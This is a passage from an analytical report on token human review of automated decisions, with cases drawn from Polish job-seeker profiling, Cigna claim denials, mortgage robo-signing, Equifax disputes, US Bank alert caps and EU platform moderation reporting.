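Caseworkers could accept the profile the software proposed without explanation, but they had to type a justification if they disagreed with it, as Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur confirm. The screen also displayed a warning, highlighted in green, that the system registered all changes of profile, and the ministry could inspect them.

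According to ministry figures from 2015, caseworkers changed the profile in 0.58% of cases. Nearly half of the caseworkers (49.3%) had changed a profile at least once, so many knew how to. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur give a higher but still low figure from a later study, "below 4 per cent".

Suppose an interview takes five minutes and writing a justification takes three. A caseworker who sees 60 people in a day and changes six of the results spends 18 minutes writing justifications, enough time for three more interviews. Accepting all 60 results takes no extra time and attracts no attention from the ministry.

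The extra work probably matters most in doubtful cases. A caseworker who is certain that a profile is wrong, and knows that the person will lose a training place because of it, may well write the justification, but one who only vaguely suspects a mistake has a good reason to let the result stand. Vague doubts often prompt a reviewer to look more closely, but a caseworker with a backlog of interviews is unlikely to follow them up.

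There are reasonable arguments for requiring a justification. Before 2014, critics complained that caseworkers made arbitrary decisions and favoured people who would easily have found work anyway. Written reasons make favouritism easier to detect and may also deter wrong overrides.

But these arguments for asking reviewers for reasons don't explain why only those who disagree should have to give them. An office could also ask for a short reason for a random sample of the automated decisions that reviewers accept. This would take less time than explaining every acceptance, and it would reduce the advantage of agreeing. It wouldn't guarantee careful thought, since caseworkers could paste in the same sentence each time.

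There is evidence that the software's results in Poland were often doubtful, although a low override rate, like the approval figures from Utah, could simply reflect accurate software. The *Uzasadnienie* cites an inspection by the Supreme Audit Office, which found that in most of the employment offices it visited, unemployed people had trouble understanding some of the questions. The auditors thought this could lead to unsuitable profiles. They did not estimate how many profiles were wrong, so nobody can calculate a catch rate, but it is hard to believe that only one in 170 should have been changed.

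### Changes that the log missed

Caseworkers could also influence the result because they entered most of the answers. One question, about what made it difficult for the person to take up work, had 22 possible answers. Homelessness and a criminal record were not among them, although people often mentioned both. One caseworker told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that for a homeless person she might tick "too much competition", reasoning that employers don't want to hire people without an address. Another approach was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile, whatever the score.

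HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from a Berlin research institute on the internet and society, reports that some caseworkers adjusted the profile to suit what the jobseeker wanted. Others treated the software's result as one part of a broader assessment, and many effectively let the computer decide. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), a study based on interviews, documents and statistics, found that caseworkers were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it. Some worked round it without openly correcting it.

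The 0.58% therefore understates how much people influenced the outcomes. If a caseworker chose the answers with a particular profile in mind, the log would show an accepted result even though a person had made the decision. The interviews show that this happened, but not how often. The figure does not prove that caseworkers deferred to the machine in the other 99.42% of cases.

Hidden adjustments are a poor substitute for open overrides, though, because they leave no reasons for a supervisor to check and can hurt the jobseeker as easily as help. A caseworker who had decided that someone was lazy could choose the answers accordingly, and the jobseeker would never see them. The ministry had promoted the software as a way to make decisions more transparent, but by making open disagreement laborious and conspicuous, it probably encouraged caseworkers to exercise their judgement where nobody could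 examine it.

### What caseworkers gained from a third profile

Nobody rewarded Polish caseworkers for reviews, but their offices had a target for getting people into jobs. Offices that did well received extra money, which they could pay out as staff bonuses. Flaszyńska writes that the low-paid employees often thought of the bonus as an additional month's salary. One manager told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska about "picking raisins", which meant spending the budget on motivated people who were likely to find work.

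Caseworkers met some people in the second profile as often as once a week, but some in the third as rarely as twice a year. One caseworker called it "a big plus" that she didn't have to take care of people in the third profile, because it left her more time for those she could help. If the software proposed the third profile, moving someone to the second could therefore mean writing a justification and then having more meetings with a person who might be hard to place.

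Her attitude may not have been cynical, since many staff believed that people in the third profile had registered only for the health insurance and didn't want help. In the first half of 2019, 41% of newly registered people gave insurance as their main reason. But some in this profile were ill, homeless or caring for a relative, and a caseworker would have needed more than five minutes to tell them apart from people who didn't want help.

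### Why Poland abolished profiling

According to the *Uzasadnienie*, 327 employment offices filled in a questionnaire about the Polish profiling system in spring 2016. Of these, 44.6% answered that profiling did not help them direct assistance better, and another 21.4% found it hard to say. Just over half thought the system too inflexible, mainly because each profile came with a closed list of permitted help. People often cite this survey as evidence against the system. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that 44% of job centre staff considered the tool useless in their everyday work, but the respondents were offices, not individual employees.

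Still, caseworkers changed very few profiles, even though nearly half the offices surveyed saw no benefit from them. Some of the criticism, however, was about which programmes each profile allowed, and an override could move a person to another list but couldn't add a missing programme to a list.

A case brought by the Polish ombudsman ended profiling. On 6 June 2018, the Constitutional Tribunal struck down the provision that let a minister regulate profiling by decree (*The management of assistance intended for the unemployed K 53/16*). The judges held that parliament had to specify by statute what personal data the offices could use. They gave the government 12 months, and it chose to abolish the profiles.

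The judges did not rule on whether caseworkers were reviewing the results properly. They also rejected the ombudsman's complaint that people could not appeal separately against their profile, finding this constitutional. That made the caseworker's review more important, because it was the main chance to correct a mistake before it affected the person. The safeguard looked strong on paper, since the *Uzasadnienie* states that the caseworker who conducted the interview took the final decision.

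The questionnaire remained as an optional aid. Flaszyńska reports that the ministry kept the scoring formula but no longer required offices to calculate a score, and that it added space for people to answer in their own words. Caseworkers could also offer any form of help the law provided, whatever the score, so nobody had to override the software any more.

### Cigna's bulk denials

Polish caseworkers met the people they were classifying, but doctors at Cigna rejected claims without opening the patient's file, according to former employees cited in *How Cigna saves millions when its doctors reject claims without reading them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica with The Capitol Forum. A system called PxDx compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of tests and procedures that Cigna considered acceptable for it, and marked the claim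 for rejection if the two didn't match. Company doctors then signed off the denials in batches, the former employees said.

Rucker and colleagues report that internal documents showed Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor rejected about 60,000 in a single month. Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, a trade publication's summary of the investigation, quotes a former Cigna doctor as saying, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

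At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, so one doctor could get through them in less than three working weeks. At five minutes each, about the time a Polish caseworker had for an interview, they would take 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full-time for the two months. The difference gives some idea of how much an insurer can save by making its reviews a formality.

More time alone would have helped little, because a doctor who has only a diagnosis code and a procedure code, without the medical record, can't tell whether an unusual test was justified. Some of the denials may have been correct, since a mismatch between diagnosis and treatment can be a valid reason not to pay, but the doctors couldn't identify the wrong ones.

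Appeals were unlikely to reveal the mistakes either. Former employees said Cigna knew that many patients would pay the bill to avoid appealing. A low number of appeals would therefore be weak evidence that the decisions were sound, and the company saved money each time a patient paid instead of appealing.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete", according to ProPublica. The company said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the software could automatically approve claims with the correct diagnosis codes. Automating approvals is sensible, because a patient whose claim is paid at once does not need a doctor's review, but the dispute is about the claims the system did not pay.

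In many states, a company doctor must review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. A former Cigna official who helped devise the system said that the team had thought it might fall into a "legal gray zone", but that the company's lawyers had approved it. If a rule requires only that a doctor review each denial, an insurer can argue that a signature is enough.

A stricter rule could require the doctor to open the medical record and state which part supports the denial. An insurer's doctors could still comply by opening each file for a second and pasting in a standard reason. But an auditor could compare that reason with the record, which is impossible when the only evidence of a review is a signature.

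### Whether a target caused the token reviews

A review target is a poor explanation for rubber-stamping in Poland, because caseworkers took part in every decision and their offices gained nothing by recording more reviews. Better explanations are lack of time, the extra work of disagreeing, and the lighter workload that a third profile brought. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, argues that earlier research had concentrated on the mental limits that make people rely too much on machines. It found that policy, organisation, professional factors and technology also shaped how caseworkers supervised the algorithm.

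Automation bias may still have played a part. A caseworker can be critical of an algorithm in general and still defer to it in a particular case, as experienced radiologists did when they followed wrong suggestions in the mammography experiment. The Polish evidence can't separate these causes, because the interviews were short and the justification was compulsory nationwide. If some offices had dropped the justification while others kept it, comparing their override rates would have shown how much it mattered.

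At Cigna, the legal requirement was in effect a review target of 100% for medical denials. It probably explains why doctors were involved at all, since the software had already picked the claims to reject and the doctors added no medical judgement. Without the requirement, Cigna could have let the software send the denials directly, which would have ended the token reviews but left patients no better off.

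But the requirement doesn't explain why the reviews were empty, because Cigna could have met it by showing doctors the records and employing enough of them to read the files. Instead, it designed a cheaper process to save money on reviews and claims. Abolishing the target would have left that incentive in place. Neither organisation could have raised its review rate, because officially a person had already reviewed every case.

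## Hollow review counts in lending

American insurers often needed a doctor's signature to refuse a claim, and mortgage companies needed an employee's signature to foreclose on a home. In many states, a foreclosure must go through a court. The servicer, which collects payments and keeps the records, can ask the judge to decide without a trial by filing an affidavit, a sworn statement that the borrower has stopped paying and owes a certain sum. The sum comes from the servicer's computer system. The signer must have personal knowledge of the facts, which in practice means having looked at the records.

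The affidavit rule resembles a review target of 100%, since it requires a sworn human check of every file, and some servicers met it much as Cigna did. However, the decision isn't automated, because a judge still decides the case.

### Affidavits that nobody had checked

In June 2010 Jeffrey Stephan, an employee of the mortgage company GMAC, testified in a foreclosure case in Maine. According to ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal*, he signed 6,000 to 8,000 foreclosure documents a month, and possibly 10,000. Neither he nor his team had verified the information in the affidavits. If he had done nothing else for eight hours a day, he would have had 60 to 100 seconds for each document. He also signed without a notary present.

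Beth Ann Cottrell, who signed documents at Chase, had testified a month earlier that she had no personal knowledge of them but did have "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge". Relying on staff in this way might work within an office if they have read the files, but a court would then want the staff to swear the oath.

The Star-Advertiser's *'Robo-signers' were no experts* reports that some signers could not define "affidavit" and that several admitted they had known they were lying. Peter Ticktin, the lawyer who gathered 150 of the signers' depositions, was defending 3,000 homeowners, so he had an incentive to look for bad examples, but they were testifying under oath.

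A court that counted affidavits would have found one in every file, but the affidavits didn't show how long the signers had spent on them. The Congressional Research Service's *“Robo-Signing” and Other Alleged Documentation Problems in Judicial and Nonjudicial Foreclosure Processes* explains that robo-signing came to light because some homeowners contested their foreclosures and their lawyers questioned the signers.

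The Federal Reserve and three other banking regulators visited 14 servicers in late 2010. According to the GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, they found pervasive problems with how servicers prepared documents and supervised foreclosures, but few foreclosures that should not have gone ahead. Most of the borrowers had probably stopped paying, so a servicer could skip the check and still usually be right, but the affidavits were meant to protect borrowers who had kept paying.

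The regulators ordered an independent review of the files to find out who had been harmed. American Banker reports that 14 banks and thrifts began writing to 4 million borrowers who had lost their homes in 2009 and 2010, offering to have their cases reviewed. Many of these cases never got a full review. In February 2013, the regulators amended their orders for servicers that had agreed to make payments to borrowers instead. Reading the files properly afterward proved to be a very large job, which suggests how much work the signers had skipped.

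### Sending the complaint back to the lender

Credit bureaus collect payment records from lenders and sell reports on individual borrowers. The EU's Court of Justice held in its SCHUFA ruling that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. A wrong entry in a person's report can lower their score. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), an American advocacy group, cites a Federal Trade Commission study in which one consumer in five had a verified error in their report and one in 20 had a serious one.

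Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, a credit bureau that receives a complaint about an entry must carry out a "reasonable reinvestigation", normally within 30 days. It must also pass the complaint to the lender with all the relevant information, and consider whatever the consumer sends in. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, found in its *Consent Order* (2025) that Equifax, one of the three big bureaus, did not meet these requirements. Equifax accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

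Suppose a woman writes to Equifax that she has paid off a store card, and encloses a letter from the store to prove it. An agent fills in a form with one or two numeric codes for the general type of complaint and may add a line of text, which is sometimes garbled. The form and the enclosed letter go to the store through a shared computer platform. The store replies with a two-digit code, meaning either that the entry is correct or that Equifax should change or delete it. Equifax follows the code and sends the woman the result in a computer-generated letter.

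If she had complained online, she would have had to choose from a list of descriptions that covered less than a quarter of the available codes. Equifax's agents did not look at most of the documents people uploaded, although company policy required them to. Equifax also rejected otherwise reliable documents for reasons such as showing only part of an account number.

The CFPB found that Equifax accepted the lender's answer without any review in the vast majority of disputes, even when it held information that contradicted the answer. If someone complained more than twice about the same item within 90 days, Equifax presumed the later complaints were frivolous unless they contained something new. This rule discarded useful evidence, because a repeated complaint is one of the few signs a bureau gets that an earlier review may have failed.

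Equifax handles about 765,000 disputes a month. Reviewing each one for ten minutes would take 127,500 hours a month, the work of about 760 full-time reviewers. A regulator counting closed disputes would record every copied answer as a completed reinvestigation. The dates would show when Equifax missed a deadline, as it often did, but an answer copied on time would look the same as a careful one. The CFPB found the problem by examining the company's procedures and systems, including what Equifax sent to lenders and what it did with their replies.

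The law requires the bureau to reinvestigate a complaint as well as pass it to the lender, and the duty to reinvestigate would be pointless if the bureau could fulfil it by copying the lender's reply. The lender also supplied the disputed entry, so it may just consult the same faulty record again. The CFPB added that Equifax could have made further checks cheaply and had evidence that some lenders were unreliable.

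Courts have let claims based on this argument proceed, without yet deciding whether the bureaus broke the law. The CFPB's *Experian Information Solutions, Inc* (2025) page describes a similar suit against another of the big bureaus, which a judge refused to dismiss in October 2025. Orrick's *District court allows consumer credit reporting lawsuit to proceed* (2026) describes an Illinois case in which a woman's credit report still showed a growing debt even though her card issuer had credited back late fees and interest. The court also refused to dismiss her claim that three credit bureaus had failed to reinvestigate properly.

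Equifax had to pay a $15 million penalty for these and other violations. The CFPB traced the failures back to at least October 2017. At the current rate, Equifax would have handled about 66 million disputes since then, so the penalty comes to about 23 cents a dispute, much less than a reviewer earns in ten minutes.

The order's new duties may matter more than the money. Equifax must set rules for spotting illogical answers from lenders and resolve them before closing a dispute. It must read a sample of complete dispute records every quarter. When a complaint is repeated, it must look at the earlier ones before siding with the lender. It must also track how often each lender confirms disputed entries as correct, gives illogical answers and attracts repeat complaints. A high confirmation rate and many repeat complaints suggest the lender isn't checking the disputed entries.

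Some evidence suggests that the order made a difference. ProPublica (2026) examined complaints to the CFPB about the bureaus. Experian resolved nearly 20% of them in the consumer's favour in 2024 but less than 1% in 2025, and TransUnion's share roughly halved. Equifax, which had accepted the order in January 2025, showed no similar fall. More weak complaints in 2025 would have lowered the share even if the reviews hadn't changed, but Equifax would probably have received them too. With only three companies, the comparison can't rule out other explanations.

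### Rechecking one mortgage in ten

American mortgage lending has something close to a true review-rate target. Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company that buys home loans from lenders, requires them to recheck a sample of the loans they have made. The current rule, *Lender Post-Closing Quality Control Review Process* (2026), took effect in April 2026. Each month a lender must either pick at least 10% of its loans at random or draw a statistically valid sample. The rule covers all the lender's loans, whether people or software assessed the applications.

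Reviewers have to go through the full file, and the lender must finish the whole cycle within 90 days of the month in which it made or acquired the loan. The lender must also select a separate sample of loans with a higher risk of error or fraud, which can't replace the random one. These conditions resemble those in the American rule on cervical smears, except that laboratories do the second reading before they report a result. Mortgage reviewers open the file after the borrower has the money, so the random sample serves mainly to estimate how many loans have defects. It excludes applicants whom the lender wrongly refused, because they never got a loan.

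For an estimate, the number of files matters more than the percentage. Fannie Mae's statistical option requires a 95% confidence level and a precision of 2%, over six months. If p is the share of loans with defects, the number of files needed from a large pool is roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / 0.02²

At a defect rate of 5%, the statistical option requires a sample of 456 files, before adjusting for the number of loans. Over six months, a lender making 10,000 loans a month would have to review 6,000 files under the 10% option but only about 450 under the statistical one. A lender making 100 loans a month would review 60 files under the 10% option, and its estimate of the defect rate could easily be five percentage points out. To reach the required precision, it would have to review about 260 of its 600 files, or 43%. The 10% option therefore makes large lenders review far more files than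 an estimate requires, and small lenders too few.

Many lenders pay an outside company to do the reviews. Fannie Mae's earlier guidance, *Beyond the Guide*, requires these lenders to recheck 10% of the outside company's work every month for missed or incorrect findings. Only about one loan in a hundred gets this second review, but it lets the lender find out whether the first reviewers are reading the files.

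The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures lenders against losses when borrowers default, also requires quality control. Lenders that approve loans on its behalf must review every early payment default, meaning a loan that defaults within its first six months. The target is 100%, but it covers only a small group of loans in which mistakes and fraud are especially likely.

### Findings left in a closet

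In May 2011 the US government sued Deutsche Bank and its mortgage subsidiary MortgageIT over FHA-insured loans. The Justice Department alleged that the companies had not reviewed all early payment defaults and had grossly understaffed their quality control. MortgageIT had one employee dedicated to auditing FHA loans, and after Deutsche Bank bought the company, it moved that person to loan production.

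MortgageIT had also hired an outside firm, Tena, to review closed FHA loans in 2004. Tena found serious violations, but the government alleged that MortgageIT stuffed Tena's letters unopened into a closet, according to National Mortgage News' *U.S. Sues DB, MortgageIT Over FHA Underwriting*. Tena had read the files and found the problems, so a regulator who counted the reviews, or even checked their quality, might have been satisfied. The regulator would have noticed the failure only by asking what MortgageIT had changed in response.

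The government relied mainly on the company's own word. The Justice Department said that MortgageIT had falsely certified to the US housing department, HUD, that it had the required quality control. More than once, HUD found violations and MortgageIT falsely replied that it had corrected them. Such a certification gives a regulator even less to go on than a review rate, because it has no number to compare with the files.

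HUD's inspector general reviewed 21 FHA loans and other documents and referred the findings to prosecutors. Deutsche Bank settled for $202.3 million in May 2012. MortgageIT admitted that it had not fully followed the rules on quality control and on reviewing early payment defaults. In a separate suit, the Justice Department accused Citi of encouraging its business staff to manipulate quality-control reports.

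### Fewer alerts for the same investigators

A bank can also keep its review rate high by giving its reviewers fewer cases. American banks have to report transactions that look like money laundering. Software raises alerts about unusual activity, and investigators decide which transactions to report. If a transaction raises no alert, usually nobody looks at it.

US Bank, then the fifth-largest bank in the country, limited the number of alerts from its main scoring tool. The limit fell from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even though the bank was growing, according to a statement of facts that the Justice Department and the bank's parent company agreed on. The bank also used 22 narrower rules to find suspicious activity, and it capped alerts from the six that produced the most. For much of the period, it had only 25 to 30 investigators.

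Suppose a bank's software would raise 1,500 alerts a month and its investigators can handle 500, so the review rate is 33%. If the bank sets the software to raise only 500, the rate becomes 100%, although the investigators do the same work. The other 1,000 cases drop out of the denominator, as relabelled decisions do.

In June 2013 the software flagged more than 57,000 customers for their wire transfers, though some may have been counted twice. Investigators reviewed fewer than 100 of them, or less than 0.2% as a share of all those flagged. If 30 investigators had reviewed every customer and done nothing else all month, they would have had about five minutes for each. With so few staff, it was sensible to concentrate on some cases, but the bank could have hired more people or told its regulator how much it was leaving out.

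The bank cut the alerts from its scoring tool because, according to internal memos, the specific rules were better at finding suspicious activity, so investigators should spend their time on those. Reviewing the riskiest cases first works if the remaining cases contain few problems. From 2007 the bank tested whether they did by having investigators look at some cases just below the cut-off.

By October 2009, 17 of the 47 cases tested below the cut-off had led to a report to the authorities (36%, though an internal memo gave 26%). In the year to November 2011, the share averaged between 30% and 80%, depending on the rule. Staff wanted to lower the cut-off but didn't have enough investigators, and in April 2012 the bank stopped the tests. The reason recorded in the minutes was that most of these customers would eventually cross the cut-off. The employee who had come up with this explanation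 acknowledged that it was based on a small sample, in which fewer than half had done so.

Later checks found unexplained activity in some of the excluded accounts. According to the Justice Department's *Complaint* (2018), an outside consultant examined 68 accounts that the capped rules had flagged in 2013 but the bank had not investigated. The consultant could find no reasonable explanation for the activity in 26 of them. The same was true of 21 of 97 accounts that had fallen below the scoring tool's limit.

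A new compliance officer arrived in 2012 and ordered an end to the limit on the scoring tool. In February 2013, the bank replaced the limit with a minimum score. Staff had picked the score that would produce about 500 alerts, and the monthly number stayed between 380 and 610. A regulator looking at the settings would have seen what looked like a risk threshold in place of the quota.

In 2008 and 2010, the bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), received documents showing monthly alert targets, the number of alerts the bank was working on and results from the tests. Bank officials did not disclose that they had set the limits to match staffing levels, even when the OCC asked how they managed alerts. The OCC had repeatedly warned them against doing so. The counts were accurate, but the OCC also needed to know how the bank had chosen the limits.

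Even the check on the software was a token review. The OCC had recommended an independent validation, but according to the *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) from FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit, the employee who managed the software wrote the validation and asked a colleague to sign it. He assured the colleague that he was "not making any representation" that he was validating anything. He explained that a proper outside review would have cost at least tens of thousands of dollars, and that the colleague was "sufficient" until a regulator insisted on one.

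More questions from the OCC in 2014 finally led the bank's chief risk officer to hire outside lawyers to investigate. The bank later re-examined several six-month periods, covering the capped alerts and other gaps in its monitoring. The review produced 24,179 new alerts and 2,121 late reports, on transactions worth $719 million. The capped alerts accounted for 987 of these reports. Because the bank re-examined only part of the period, it must have missed more.

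The penalties totaled $613 million, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2018), and also covered the bank's failure to report a customer involved in an illegal lending scheme. In 2020 FinCEN fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer, Michael LaFontaine, $450,000 for failing to prevent the violations.

No law required US Bank to review a particular share of its alerts, and the bank kept the limits mainly to save money on staff. The Justice Department asked the court to require the bank to meet with FinCEN once a year for two years, explain why it had enough investigators, and describe any independent tests of its alerts.

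## Counting moderators and automated removals on online platforms

US Bank's investigators could review only a fraction of what the bank's software flagged. Social media companies handle far more cases and let software decide many of them alone. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, counted 630 million records of moderation decisions from the EU's eight largest social media platforms for the second half of 2025. Reviewing them all at five minutes each would have kept about 55,000 people busy full-time. EU law requires platforms to publish how many moderators they have and to label each removal by how automated it was, but it doesn't set a review rate for these decisions. China has set a ratio of moderators to livestreams.

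### From detection to appeal

Platforms usually notice a post because software flags it or somebody reports it. In the EU, platforms must give priority to reports from "trusted flaggers", organisations that a national authority has approved for their expertise in illegal content.

Software may also decide what happens to a post after it is flagged. According to Facebook's own description, quoted in *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023), the software typically removes or demotes a post that it rates as likely enough to break the rules. It also selects posts for human review based on how severe the suspected violation is, how widely the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. X describes a similar split, in which some flagged posts go to a reviewer and the software acts on others directly.

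Suppose someone uploads a cooking video and the software mistakes the knife for a weapon. If the video scores 97 out of 100, the software removes it at once, and no person looks at it unless the uploader complains. If it scores 70, it joins a queue for a moderator, and if it scores 20, it stays up. Leaving the video up is as automated as removing it, but EU platforms have to file a record only when they restrict something. If a violent video scored 20 by mistake, it would not appear in any count of removals.

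### One moderator for every 50 livestreams

On 23 November 2020, China's National Radio and Television Administration issued a notice on livestreaming. *Notice issued for real-name management of livestreams, online shows* (Zhao, 2020) describes its main subject, real-name registration for streamers and for viewers who tip them. According to *China blocks teens, unverified users from spending on livestreaming apps* (Chen), platforms must also assign one frontline moderator to every 50 channels. Each quarter, they must report their numbers of streamers, channels and moderators to provincial authorities.

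If all 50 channels broadcast continuously and one moderator is always on duty, each channel gets 3,600 / 50 = 72 seconds of attention an hour. If the moderator only has to be on the payroll and works 40 of the 168 hours in a week, this falls to about 17 seconds. But few people stream around the clock. If each channel is live for three hours a day, the same employee has a little over two minutes for each hour of broadcasting.

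Even a moderator who watches a channel for 72 seconds an hour leaves it unwatched 98% of the time. If the moderator does this in six-second looks, one every five minutes, they have about a 5% chance of seeing any part of a ten-second incident, although they would see some of an incident that lasted five minutes. Software that picks out suspicious channels could improve these odds a lot, though not for incidents it misses.

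The notice sets a genuine review target, but there is little evidence of what it achieved. The rules took effect immediately, according to Caixin Global's *China takes aim at underage splurging on livestreamers* (2020). A platform short of moderators couldn't have hired and trained more by the next day, so it would have had an incentive to give other employees the title. It is unknown whether any platform did so. The news coverage dates from around the announcement, too early to show how platforms met the ratio, and the quarterly figures go to provincial officials. Some platforms may already have had enough moderators.

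### Moderators by language

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets no such ratio. The final text from the Council of the European Union requires platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU to report every six months on the staff they dedicate to moderation there. They must break the number down by official language and describe the moderators' qualifications, training and support.

Reporting moderators by language is useful because a moderator who can't read Maltese can only produce a token review of a post in Maltese. A count of zero for a language is therefore informative, but a positive count is harder to interpret, partly because of how platforms have to count. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), which sets out the reporting templates, requires platforms to count a moderator once for every language they speak at upper-intermediate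 level or better. Ten moderators who all speak German, French and English therefore add 30 to the language figures. Platforms report the total separately, in full-time equivalents.

The first reports to use these templates came out in early 2026. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that all its moderators were proficient in English, though only 4% worked exclusively in it. The two platforms share moderators, and some of those who work in languages such as Spanish and Portuguese also cover posts from outside the EU. X reported a number of English-speaking moderators slightly higher than its total number of moderators. YouTube listed 6,024 people as "language-agnostic" without explaining what they did.

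These figures don't show how long a moderator spends on a post. A platform could double its moderators' workload and still report the same number of staff. The templates require platforms to report the median time between receiving a notice and acting on it, but the notice could spend most of that time in a queue, and a shorter median could mean either more staff or hastier reviews.

### How software can be 100% accurate and miss half the violations

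The templates also require platforms to report three measures of how well their moderation software classifies posts. Accuracy is the share of all posts that the software classifies correctly. Precision is the share of the posts it removes that broke a rule, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that it finds.

Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.00, a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.52. All three figures can be true at once if violations are rare. In a hypothetical set of a million posts, 1,000 break the rules. The software removes 542 posts, of which 520 are violations and 22 are not. It has found 52% of the violations, and 96% of its removals are right. It has made 502 mistakes in a million posts, so its accuracy is 99.95%, which rounds to 1.00. Software that removed nothing would still be 99.9% accurate, because only 1,000 of the posts break the rules.

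Accuracy is thus close to useless here, and recall is the most informative of the three. Recall is also the hardest to measure, because someone has to search for violations among the posts that the software left alone. YouTube reported a recall of 0.0015 for ordinary posts and 0.9996 for advertisements. The first figure would mean that its software misses nearly every violation in ordinary posts, but YouTube may have calculated the two figures differently.

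The reported precision depends on the quality of human review as well. Meta has stated that it uses human reviewers to assess how accurate its software is. Suppose software removes 1,000 posts and 100 of the removals are wrong, but the people checking a platform's software notice only 50 of the mistakes. The platform will report a precision of 95% when the true figure is 90%. Token reviews would make the software look better than it is, and the better it looked, the less reason anyone would have to check it. (Platforms can also score individual moderators on accuracy, which raises problems of its own.)

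The DSA requires these measures for each official language, since a system that works well in English may do badly in Estonian. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages. X covered seven, while Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country, which is a poor substitute in a country with several official languages, such as Belgium. Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat said it doesn't generally track the language of what people post.

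### "Fully", "partially" or "not" automated

When a platform restricts a post or an account, it has to send the user a statement of reasons that discloses any use of automation. It also files a version without personal data in a public database run by the European Commission. Each entry records whether software detected the content and whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated.

The European Commission's live summary of the database has shown 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms in six months, 43% of them fully automated. As Maynard points out in *DSA statements of reasons*, this average reveals little about social media, because Google Shopping files the large majority of the statements, mostly about product listings. If Google changed how it labels delisted products, the EU-wide automated share could jump even if Facebook and TikTok moderated posts exactly as before.

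"Partially automated" is the vaguest label, since it covers both token and careful reviews. Pinterest used it, together with "not detected by automated means", for 99% of its 169 million records in the second half of 2025. If a person had spent just ten seconds on each, the work would have taken about 480 full-time moderators for the six months. A regulator could compare that figure with the number of moderators Pinterest reports. A mismatch wouldn't prove the label wrong, because software might remove thousands of copies of an image after a person had judged it once. But each copy would still count as a decision with some human involvement.

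In their earlier audit, Trujillo and colleagues examined all 353 million records that the same eight platforms filed in the database's first 100 days, from September 2023, and compared the labels with the platforms' own transparency reports. Facebook and Instagram had marked no decisions as fully automated. Yet in its reports for April to September 2023, Meta stated that it had automatically removed 47 million pieces of content on Facebook, or 94% of all removals there, and 75 million on Instagram, or 98%.

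In the database, 100% of Facebook's decisions have some human involvement. The company's own report suggests about 6% for removed content. The two sources cover different periods, but that can't explain such a large gap. Trujillo and colleagues suggest that Meta may have chosen "partially" because people check the software's accuracy in general. They disagree with that reading because nobody takes part in the individual decision. They are surely right, since hardly any decision would be fully automated if occasional checks on a system counted as involvement in each of its decisions.

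Platforms do not always exaggerate the human role. TikTok's labels understated it. In the database, 95% of its relevant removals were labelled automated, compared with 45% in its own report for a partly overlapping period. The DSA sets no limit on the share of removals that software may decide alone, so a platform gains little legally from choosing "partially". In data protection and employment law, by contrast, calling a decision something other than fully automated can free an organisation from a duty.

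### Two records of the same removals

The common templates were meant to make such comparisons easier. When the first reports appeared, the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) presented them as a way for regulators and civil society to hold platforms accountable. In the 2026 audit, Trujillo and colleagues compared the reports with the database. The table shows the number of times, according to each source, that each platform acted on its own initiative against breaches of its terms, and the two figures should match.

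| Platform, July to December 2025 | Actions in the database (millions) | Actions in the platform's report (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.17 | 29.95 |
| X | none | 20.87 |

Calculating a reliable review rate requires a reliable count of decisions. For YouTube, the report contains about 176 times as many actions as the database, so a researcher who used the database to study how often people take part in YouTube's decisions would see less than 1% of them.

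The labels were also still inconsistent. Facebook and Instagram again marked no decision as fully automated, despite reporting extensive automation. Pinterest, YouTube and LinkedIn declared far more automation in their reports than in the database. YouTube's report and database records gave nearly the same number of restricted advertisements, 48 to 49 million, but very different shares handled by software alone. On the audit's scale, the gap between those shares was nearly as large as the one between 50% and 100%. TikTok's two shares had become fairly close, and it labelled 91% of its records fully automated.

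The templates may have caused some of this confusion. They require the number of decisions made "solely" by automated means and the number made without any, but have no entry for mixed cases. One column's heading refers to measures taken after solely automated *detection*, while its instructions define it as measures taken solely by automated means. A platform where software finds every bad post and a moderator decides every case could count all of its measures in that column if it followed the heading, or none if it followed the instructions.

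Trujillo and colleagues suspect that the two kinds of record come from partly separate procedures inside each company. That seems more likely than a plan to mislead, since a company that wanted to deceive would presumably have made its public figures agree. Kaushal and colleagues had reached similar conclusions about the database in *Automated Transparency* (2024), which examined 131 million records from all kinds of large platforms and found that the database left platforms a great deal of discretion over what to declare.

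### X and its missing automation

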